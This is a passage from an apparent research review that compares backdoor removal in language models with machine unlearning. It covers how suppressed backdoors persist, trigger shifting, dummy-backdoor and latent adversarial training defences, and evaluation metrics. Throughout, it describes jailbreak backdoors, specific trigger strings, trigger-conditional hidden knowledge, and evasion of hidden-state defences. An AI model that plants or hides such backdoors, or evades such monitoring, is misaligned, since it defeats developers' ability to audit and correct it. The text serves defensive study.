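Suppose a model has only three components, and removing the French backdoor moves them by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 on texts with the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor moves them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 on the same texts, the distance is 0.2. If removing "Bob" moves them by 0.1, 0 and 0, the distance is 0.9. We would expect the French backdoor to disappear when the German one is removed, but to survive when "Bob" is removed.

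The real models followed this pattern. The ASR stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. On the Llama and Qwen models, Bouger and colleagues report average rank correlations between distance and remaining ASR of 0.875 to 0.945. Most of these figures pool all backdoors. Averaging the correlations they list for each backdoor gives 0.66 instead of 0.875 for the smallest Llama model, and 0.73 instead of 0.945 for the smallest Qwen model. Part of the difference comes from the case backdoors, which these small models had learned poorly.

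Some of the correlation between distance and ASR follows from how the distance is measured. Every removal run starts with a large distance and an ASR near 100%, before anything has changed. To stop the French output, a run has to change the last token's state from one that leads to French into one that leads to English, which is roughly what the direct removal does too. A short distance may therefore be a result of successful removal rather than its cause.

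The measure also doesn't account for direction, so two removals that turn a component's output by the same angle in opposite directions have a distance of zero. Bouger and colleagues describe the CASD as a proxy for similar changes, and it is weak evidence that the backdoors share a mechanism.

### Whether a shared route has closed

One explanation of Song and colleagues' audit of unlearned facts was that unlearning disables a shared retrieval route and leaves the individual facts in place. The equivalent for backdoors would be a component that every trigger needs to change the text. Removing one backdoor would disable this component and stop the others from working, but each trigger's link to its payload would remain.

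The spread that Bouger and colleagues found fits this idea, but it may have a simpler explanation, which they name as a limitation. All eight triggers have the same form, so the model may have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. The "Bob" and "Alice" backdoors are evidence against this as the full explanation, since their triggers have the same form and they survived. In a further test, the trigger for positive text was a row of ten owl emojis. Removing that backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, though removing the French one had little effect on it. This test covers only one pair of backdoors, so it doesn't settle whether the shared form explains the spread.

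Retraining could show whether removing one backdoor closes a route it shares with others or erases the other backdoors' own links. A researcher would take a model in which removing the German backdoor had also disabled the French and upper-case ones, and train the German one back in. If a shared route had closed, the French and upper-case backdoors should return as well, even though their triggers never appear in the retraining data. If their own links had been erased, they should stay disabled. This would apply Deeb and Roger's test for unlearned facts to a model with several backdoors. Bouger and colleagues didn't retrain their cleaned models, so their results show that suppression spreads to other backdoors, but not whether any trace of those backdoors remains in the model.

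### A dummy backdoor with the same payload

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, use the spread deliberately. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then removes it, much as Huang and colleagues did with their agent. But this dummy has the same payload as the unknown backdoor, so the defender has to know what the unknown backdoor makes the model do. In the main experiments the payload was a jailbreak, meaning that the trigger makes the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse.

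They first checked whether different triggers have similar effects on the model. For a trigger $t$, they averaged the change it makes to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ over 50 prompts:

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x)\big)$$

Unlike the CASD, this average keeps the direction of the change. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two random strings, and still 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

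Triggers might have similar effects only because they produce similar answers. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues compared the two backdoors with a jailbreak that uses an optimised string in the prompt instead of a backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three methods gave nearly the same answer, the two backdoors were still more similar to each other than either was to the prompt-based jailbreak. The sample is small, but the result suggests that backdoors have something in common beyond their output.

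The table gives the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the defender receives a model that already has an unknown backdoor. The last column is a control in which the defender trains the received model to refuse harmful requests without any dummy trigger.

| Unknown trigger | Received model | Dummy planted | Dummy removed | Refusal training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 80.8% | 1.0% | 57.6% |
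| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 91.9% | 7.1% | 87.9% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 79.8% | 2.0% | 24.2% |

Planting the dummy barely affected the unknown backdoor, whereas in Huang and colleagues' agent planting alone erased more than half of the originals. The difference may come from the payloads. In the agent, the new backdoor led to a different action and could overwrite the old one, but here both lead to the same behaviour and don't conflict. Nearly all of the reduction in the unknown backdoor came from the removal step. Refusal training alone was much less effective, except against the sentence-structure trigger, so the effect isn't just a general increase in refusals.

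Success depended on the dummy's payload matching the unknown backdoor's. When the dummy made the model begin its answer with an insult and the unknown backdoor was a jailbreak, removal lowered the ASR from 79.8% to 61.6% on Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% on Qwen. On Mistral the ASR didn't fall at all (82.8% before, 83.8% after). Iwahana and colleagues say the method barely reduces the ASR in this setting, which understates the 34-point drop on Qwen. The partial effect on Llama and Qwen resembles Bouger and colleagues' result that removing a fixed sentence weakened some backdoors of other types without clearing them.

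They also tested 4-bit rounding as a defence, and it left the random-string backdoor almost unchanged, with an ASR of 82.8%. The same operation brought forgotten text back in Zhang and colleagues' unlearned models. The backdoor study didn't round its cleaned models, which would have been the closer parallel.

After the removal, the researchers measured the attack success rate (ASR) with each trigger and without one, and the model's general helpfulness, all of which are properties of the output. They computed the trigger-activated changes in the hidden states only while both backdoors were working. Repeating this on the cleaned model would show whether the unknown trigger still shifts the hidden states in the old direction, and repeating it on a never-poisoned model would show how large that shift is for an ordinary phrase.

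### Triggers that change their target

A low ASR can also hide a trigger that is still active. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain how this happens in text classifiers. For a triggered example with the attacker's label $y^*$, let $z_k$ be the classifier's score for class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. The gradient of the loss is

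$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*} - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \ne y^*)$$

Gradient ascent lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises every other score in proportion to that class's current probability. Suppose a news classifier gives a triggered business article a probability of 0.90 for sports (the attacker's label), 0.06 for world news, 0.03 for business and 0.01 for science. Ascent raises the world news score twice as fast as the score for business, the correct class. The trigger can then cause the article to be classified as world news, but the attack success rate would be zero because it counts only sports predictions. Chapagain and colleagues call this trigger shifting.

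Their own method trains the classifier to treat an input the same way with and without the trigger:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rep}} + \lambda_3 \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{poisoned}} \rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean examples. $L_{\text{pred}}$ penalises differences between the two output distributions, and $L_{\text{rep}}$ penalises differences between the two hidden states. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ close to those of the poisoned model. The triggers come from a tool that clusters the training examples to find suspicious ones, so a poor guess at the trigger would weaken the method.

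They also evaluate differently. They insert the trigger into all test inputs, keep the true labels, and compare the accuracy with that of a model retrained on clean data only. For Llama-2 on film reviews, with a sentence structure as the trigger and "positive" as the attacker's label, the results were:

| | NPO | Trigger-invariant method | Retrained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered negative reviews labelled positive | 6.0% | 20.0% | not given |
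| Accuracy on all triggered reviews | 66.9% | 79.4% | 79.0% |

NPO looks better on the first row, which is close to the usual ASR, but it misclassifies a third of the triggered reviews. Few of the misclassified reviews are negative, so most must be positive reviews that it now labels negative. The trigger seems to push the model towards the opposite label. NPO's accuracy varied a lot over three runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The retrained model also misclassifies about a fifth of the triggered reviews, because rewriting a review to fit the trigger's sentence structure makes it harder to classify.

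The trigger-invariant method beat the best alternative in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. It failed badly on Mistral with news articles and the sentence-structure trigger, where its accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model.

Comparison with a retrained clean model is a better test than the attack success rate alone, but it still examines only outputs. Chapagain and colleagues use a training loss that aligns hidden states, yet they judge the resulting models by their classifications. Earlier results conflict on whether to expect the backdoor to return under light retraining. The method keeps the weights near those of the poisoned model, and the cleaned image classifiers that quickly regained the backdoor were the ones that stayed near their old weights. But the method also trains on triggered inputs with the right answers, and classifiers cleaned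 that way with the real trigger resisted relearning the backdoor.

Dropping the term that keeps the weights close to the poisoned model's made backdoor removal much worse. For Qwen on news articles with a word trigger, the share of triggered articles given the attacker's label rose from 9.3% to 40.9%. One would normally expect such a term to protect the backdoor.

### Erasing a concept that a trigger still reaches

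In work on text-to-image models, first published in 2025 and revised in 2026, researchers bound a trigger to a concept and then applied methods meant to erase that concept from the model. Afterward, the trigger still made the model generate the concept.

This happens because developers usually train an image model to stop drawing something by using prompts that name it, and the trigger isn't among those prompts. In a language model, an attacker could teach "seven copper lanterns" as a second cue for "Tartu". Unlearning with questions that mention Mara Velden would weaken the link from her name to "Tartu", but it wouldn't target the link from the lantern phrase.

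Text-to-image erasure of this kind is suppression by the definition used for facts and backdoors, because the model can still draw the concept given the right input. However, an attacker deliberately built this second route to the concept, so we can't infer from the result how often ordinary training creates one. A developer who tests an erased concept only with prompts that name it would pass the model whether or not a second route exists. Unlearning can also be made conditional on a trigger, so that the model appears to have forgotten something until the trigger brings it back.

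## Which tests and remedies carry over from one field to the other

Researchers have tried few of these methods in the other field, although most could be adapted. In the table, "no" means that none of the studies cited so far applies the method in the other field.

| Method | Comes from | Tried in the other field? | What it needs there | What could break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only reference | Unlearning | Yes for image classifiers, rarely for language models | A twin trained on the same data without the poison | Poison from pre-training leaves no affordable twin |
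| Retraining on some items, testing on others | Unlearning | No | A model with many backdoors | Triggers of the same form aren't independent |
| Normalised lens score | Unlearning | The scale yes, the lens no | Payload words that the lens can read while the backdoor works | The two references lie too close together |
| Activation-patching depth | Unlearning | No | The backdoored original and a twin | The original finds the trigger in the prompt again |
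| Training against probes | Unlearning | In part, for text classifiers | The trigger, and a probe for the payload | A probe for the trigger only reads the prompt |
| Exact-trigger cleaning as an upper bound | Backdoors | No | The answers of a model that never learned the fact | A fact has many cues |
| Path-aware minimisation | Backdoors | No, though researchers have studied the paths | The original weights and a bounded forget loss | The model forgets past the retain-only level |

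### Twins and held-out triggers

Comparison with a retain-only model is the easiest test to carry over, because a never-poisoned model can take its place. Min and colleagues compared cleaned image classifiers with one. For models that write free text, a never-poisoned version takes little compute to produce if the backdoor came from a short round of training. Bouger and colleagues installed their backdoors in 50 steps, so training the original model for 50 steps on the same text without the triggers would produce one. Their control run doesn't qualify, because it started from the backdoored model. For Gaperon's language triggers, producing a never-poisoned version would require repeating the pre-training.

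Deeb and Roger's test takes more work to carry over to backdoors. After removing eight backdoors from a model, a tester could retrain it on four of the triggers and measure the attack success rate (ASR) of the other four. Bouger and colleagues did only the removal step.

The test assumes that knowing some of the items doesn't help in guessing the others. The years in which unrelated events happened meet that condition, but phrases of three rare words may not, since retraining could teach the model to react to any such phrase. The tester should therefore count a held-out trigger as revived only if it brings back its own payload. Suppose the retraining data contain only the French and German triggers, and afterwards the phrase "Chai Noor Strudel" makes the model write in capitals again. Nothing in the data links that phrase to capitals, so the link must already have been in the weights.

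The small number of triggers is harder to fix. Deeb and Roger tested on 157 facts, but four held-out triggers give only four results, however many prompts the tester runs with each. The experiment would need dozens of backdoors or many models.

### A normalised score for a backdoor

J-Access places a lens reading on a scale between two reference models. Zhu and colleagues' backdoor existence coefficient uses the same scale for image classifiers, with the similarity of neurons as the reading. With a lens on a cleaned language model, the score would be

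$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{cleaned} - \text{never-poisoned}}{\text{backdoored} - \text{never-poisoned}}$$

Suppose a researcher runs 500 prompts containing "seven copper lanterns" through all three models and measures the share of prompts on which the lens shows that the phrase is present and the share on which it shows French words.

| Reading | Never-poisoned | Cleaned | Backdoored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
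| Trigger present | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.50 |
| Payload words | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.38 / 0.88 = 0.43 |

By both scores, nearly half of the backdoor remains, but the first score is much less certain because it rests on a gap of only 0.02. If the lens had found the phrase on five fewer prompts in the cleaned model, the reading would be 0.97 and the first score would be 0. With five more, the score would be 1. The same change would move the second score by only 0.01. If the prompts are treated as independent samples, the standard error is about 0.38 for the first score and 0.03 for the second.

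More prompts would reduce the error, but they wouldn't make the first score useful. Because the phrase is in the prompt, even the never-poisoned model shows it 97% of the time, so poisoning could add almost nothing. A precise score of 0.50 would mean that the cleaned model has kept half of a two-point difference in how well it carries some words forward. The payload reading has a wide gap between the poisoned and never-poisoned models because only the poisoned weights connect the phrase to French. In this example, the cleaned model still brings up French words on 40% of the prompts, compared with 2% for the never-poisoned model.

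Researchers who adopt the score should publish the three readings next to it and set a minimum gap in advance. Lee and colleagues' depth score similarly leaves out layers where the retain-only model causes almost no drop. The reading on the backdoored model also tests whether the lens can detect the backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues' language probe mostly missed Gaperon's working backdoor in the middle layers. If a lens did the same, the backdoored reading would be close to 0.02, and the score would be meaningless.

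### Copying states and training against probes

To measure how deeply a backdoor has been removed, a tester would run a prompt containing the trigger and copy hidden states from the cleaned model into the backdoored one. If the backdoored model still responds in French, the copied states still carry the trigger's signal. Copying states from the same model trained without poisoned data would give the baseline for complete removal.

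The backdoored model, however, can still detect the trigger in the prompt and rebuild the signal. In Gaperon, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 collect the signal at the last position. If a state were copied in below those layers, the heads could collect the signal again, and the cleaned model would seem to have kept the backdoor. The test would be fair only if the state were copied in above layer 7, and the tester would have to find this limit separately for each backdoor.

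Training against probes carries over less well from unlearning to backdoor removal. PARS, the method of Reisizadeh and colleagues, trains the model to defeat the best probe for the forgotten answer. Training against a probe for the trigger would teach the model to lose words in its own prompt, and a model that can't retain the trigger "seven copper lanterns" can't translate the phrase either. The probe would have to predict the payload instead, and the defender would need the trigger, or a good reconstruction of it, to produce the hidden states the probe reads.

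Chapagain and colleagues trained text classifiers with a loss that aligns the hidden states with and without the trigger just before the layer that picks the label. If the two states were identical, no probe at that point could find the trigger or the payload. A classifier can lose this information and still label a news article correctly because the article's topic doesn't depend on the trigger, but a chat model often needs the exact words of its prompt.

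They also give a bound on what remains in the output. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over labels without the trigger and $q$ the distribution with it. Then

$$\text{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q)}$$

where TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any set of labels, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence that training pushes down. With a divergence of 0.02, the trigger can't change any of these probabilities by more than 0.1. Chapagain and colleagues warn that this isn't a guarantee of deletion, since training lowers the divergence only for the triggers the defender has. The bound also covers only outputs, so a cleaned model could satisfy it and still relearn the backdoor quickly.

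### Exact cleaning as an upper bound for unlearning

Exact-trigger cleaning is unrealistic, but it shows how well a defence could do with full information. In Min and colleagues' six settings, the average attack success rate after retuning was between 0.5% and 3.3%.

Unlike most backdoor defenders, developers who unlearn a fact know exactly what they want to remove, but they don't know what the model should say afterward. The right answer to a triggered prompt is whatever the model says without the trigger, whereas the right answer to the question about Mara Velden's birthplace is whatever a model that had never heard of her would say. Getting that answer requires a retain-only model.

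TOFU has a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors, so a researcher could train the original model to imitate that model's answers to the forget-set questions and then retrain it on some of those authors. If knowledge of the other authors came back, fine-tuning on outputs would be too weak to remove it even with perfect targets. If it did not, the problem would be the targets that current methods use. The experiment would still give a less reliable upper bound on what fine-tuning can remove than it does for a backdoor, because a trigger is one phrase, while a model can be led to recall an author's birthplace by her name, her books or a question in Spanish.

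An exactly cleaned model can also replace a missing reference model. Min and colleagues trained a small network to add faint noise to pictures, so that a cleaned classifier would respond as its retuned version does. The first version of the noise also fooled never-poisoned classifiers, so its success was not evidence of a leftover backdoor. They then penalised noise that fooled the exactly cleaned model. They used that model because a defender rarely has a never-poisoned one. The new noise raised the ASR of cleaned models by 66 points on average and had little effect on never-poisoned models. Research on hazardous knowledge would benefit from a similar stand-in, but nobody has the answers needed to train one.

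### Path-aware minimisation for facts

Min and colleagues planned to apply their methods to unlearning. Path-aware minimisation, which computes gradients closer to the original weights, suits negative preference optimisation (NPO), whose gradient shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. If the probability of "Tartu" has fallen to 2% of its original value, the factor that scales NPO's gradient is about 0.04 with $\beta = 1$, and training has almost stopped. If a step back towards the original weights raised the probability to half its original value, the factor there would be 0.67, and training would continue.

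It would also keep lowering the probability of "Tartu" after the model had reached the retain-only level, so "Tartu" might end up much less likely than "Turku". The developer would need a stopping rule based on a retain-only model or a privacy test. Plain gradient ascent would be a poor choice of loss because it has no lower limit.

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, studied such paths without changing the training. They mixed the weights of an original and an unlearned model in varying proportions and found that the ability to recite the text disappears before deeper forgetting occurs. An unlearning run that stops when recitation ends may therefore stop too early, which is similar to Min and colleagues' account of backdoor defences.

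Cheng and Amiri also joined pairs of unlearned models by curves and report that combining models along a curve can make unlearning more resistant to relearning. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a related method of searching along a curve for the best unlearned image classifier.

However, a good position in weight space doesn't guarantee privacy. Cheng and Amiri found that along the curve between two models unlearned with RMU on news articles, the forgetting scores hardly changed, while a measure of privacy leakage swung between −100 and +100, where zero is ideal. A path-aware unlearned model would need a privacy test at the point where training stopped.

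### Judging the answers to triggered prompts

Unlearning studies routinely measure how much general ability a model has lost, and backdoor studies often do too. But a model with a low attack success rate (ASR) can still give bad answers to triggered prompts.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, traced backdoors in language models to a small share of the attention heads. They report that switching off about 3% of the heads lowered the ASR by more than 90%. They also built a "backdoor vector" from these heads, and using it to change a single hidden state brought the ASR close to zero.

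In 2026, a single author repeated these experiments on one kind of backdoor and published the results in a forum post, without peer review. The trigger was a statement that the current year is 2024, and the payload was a fixed sentence of refusal. The ASR counted only that exact sentence, so a slightly different refusal counted as a cure. The author had a Gemini model grade every answer as good, strange, wrong or refused, and calculated

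$$\text{behavioural ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{good answers after removal}}{\text{good answers expected without the trigger}}$$

| Model, after subtracting the backdoor vector | Good answers | Expected | Success by ASR | Success by answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30.5% | 65.6% | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 73.8% | 75% | 28% |

Switching off heads in the Llama model did even worse, with success falling from about 30% to 1%. Choosing the layer for the vector by ASR, the standard measure, also gave the wrong layer. On the Llama model, subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the lowest ASR, but 69.5% of the answers were rewordings of the same refusal. Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. The 46% success rate seems to come from layer 11, in which case success at layer 20 would be only about 5%.

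These figures need some caution because the payload was itself a refusal, which makes near copies of it especially likely, and the results may not hold for payloads such as insecure code. Planting the backdoor had also already made the models worse at ordinary questions. The author checked the grader on 280 answers and found it 95.4% accurate, but settled the disagreements after reading the grader's reasoning, which probably inflates that figure. The main point doesn't depend on fine distinctions in grading, though, since most of the hidden failures on the Llama model were plain refusals.

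Chapagain and colleagues' trigger shifting is the same problem in a classifier, where the trigger produces another wrong label instead of the attacker's. In both cases, the defender could have compared the model's answers with those of a model on which the trigger has no effect.

The usual utility check in unlearning wouldn't have caught this, because its questions about retained authors and general knowledge correspond to prompts without the trigger. The equivalent of a triggered prompt is a question about Mara Velden, and the developer has to check whether the model answers it as a retain-only model would or writes gibberish. TOFU's statistical test does part of this by comparing answer probabilities. Testing is easier after backdoor removal, because the developer can judge the answer to each triggered prompt against the answer to the same prompt without the trigger.

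### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied one remedy to both problems. Where ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs, their version searches for changes to the hidden states:

$$\delta_x = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_x L\big(g(f(x)+\delta_x),\, y\big)$$

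Here $f$ is the lower part of the model, $g$ the upper part, $\tilde y$ the unwanted answer and $y$ the wanted one. The first step finds a small change $\delta_x$ that brings out the unwanted answer, and the second trains the model to give the wanted answer despite it. In practice, the states were changed at several layers, usually four.

A defender who doesn't know the phrase "seven copper lanterns" could search for a change that makes the model answer in French, then train it to answer in English despite that change. For Velden, the defender would search for a change that makes the model produce "Tartu". The search is repeated for every example as the model changes, so it is harder to evade than a fixed lens.

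The backdoor experiments used five language models in which a secret string makes the model comply with harmful requests. These models were fine-tuned using direct preference optimisation (DPO), with and without latent adversarial training (LAT). A separate reward model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table shows results for three of the five models.

| Trigger | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, without trigger |
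|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

The improvement over DPO alone is large and didn't require the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method solves the problem raised in *Sleeper Agents*, but their scores don't support that, because the answers were still less safe with the trigger than without it, by almost four points for "ILoveAppleJuice". An odd string might lower any model's score a little, but they report no never-poisoned model for comparison.

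For unlearning, they added LAT to gradient ascent and RMU, using the hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions. They then retrained each model on just two forget-set examples for up to 20 steps. On average, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and the original model without LAT, and 59.9% with it. Their detailed results make this advantage look smaller:

| Method and subject | Before retraining | After retraining | Points gained | Share of gap closed |
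|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 | 102% |
| Gradient ascent and LAT, biology | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 | 80% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 | 45% |
| RMU and LAT, cybersecurity | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 | 35% |

The last two columns are calculated from their accuracies, with 62.5% and 43.2% as the original model's scores. The LAT models gained at least as many points as the others. Their share is lower because they started at lower accuracy, so the same gain closes less of the gap. Their lower accuracy after retraining is a benefit, but these results don't show that they relearn more slowly.

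Later work gives little direct evidence on LAT. Neither the J-Access audit nor Łucki and colleagues' attacks on unlearned models included it. Song and colleagues cite *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* by Bailey and colleagues (2025), with Sheshadri among the co-authors, as evidence that attackers can evade defences based on hidden states by disguising the activations. The citation is about such defences in general, so it is a reason for caution about LAT but not a test of it.

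Sheshadri and colleagues say that their method is hard to tune, that all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and that their results don't yet confirm that it removes the circuitry behind a behaviour. They retrained their unlearned models to test whether hazardous knowledge comes back, but they didn't retrain the models they had cleaned of backdoors, so they didn't test whether the backdoors would come back too.
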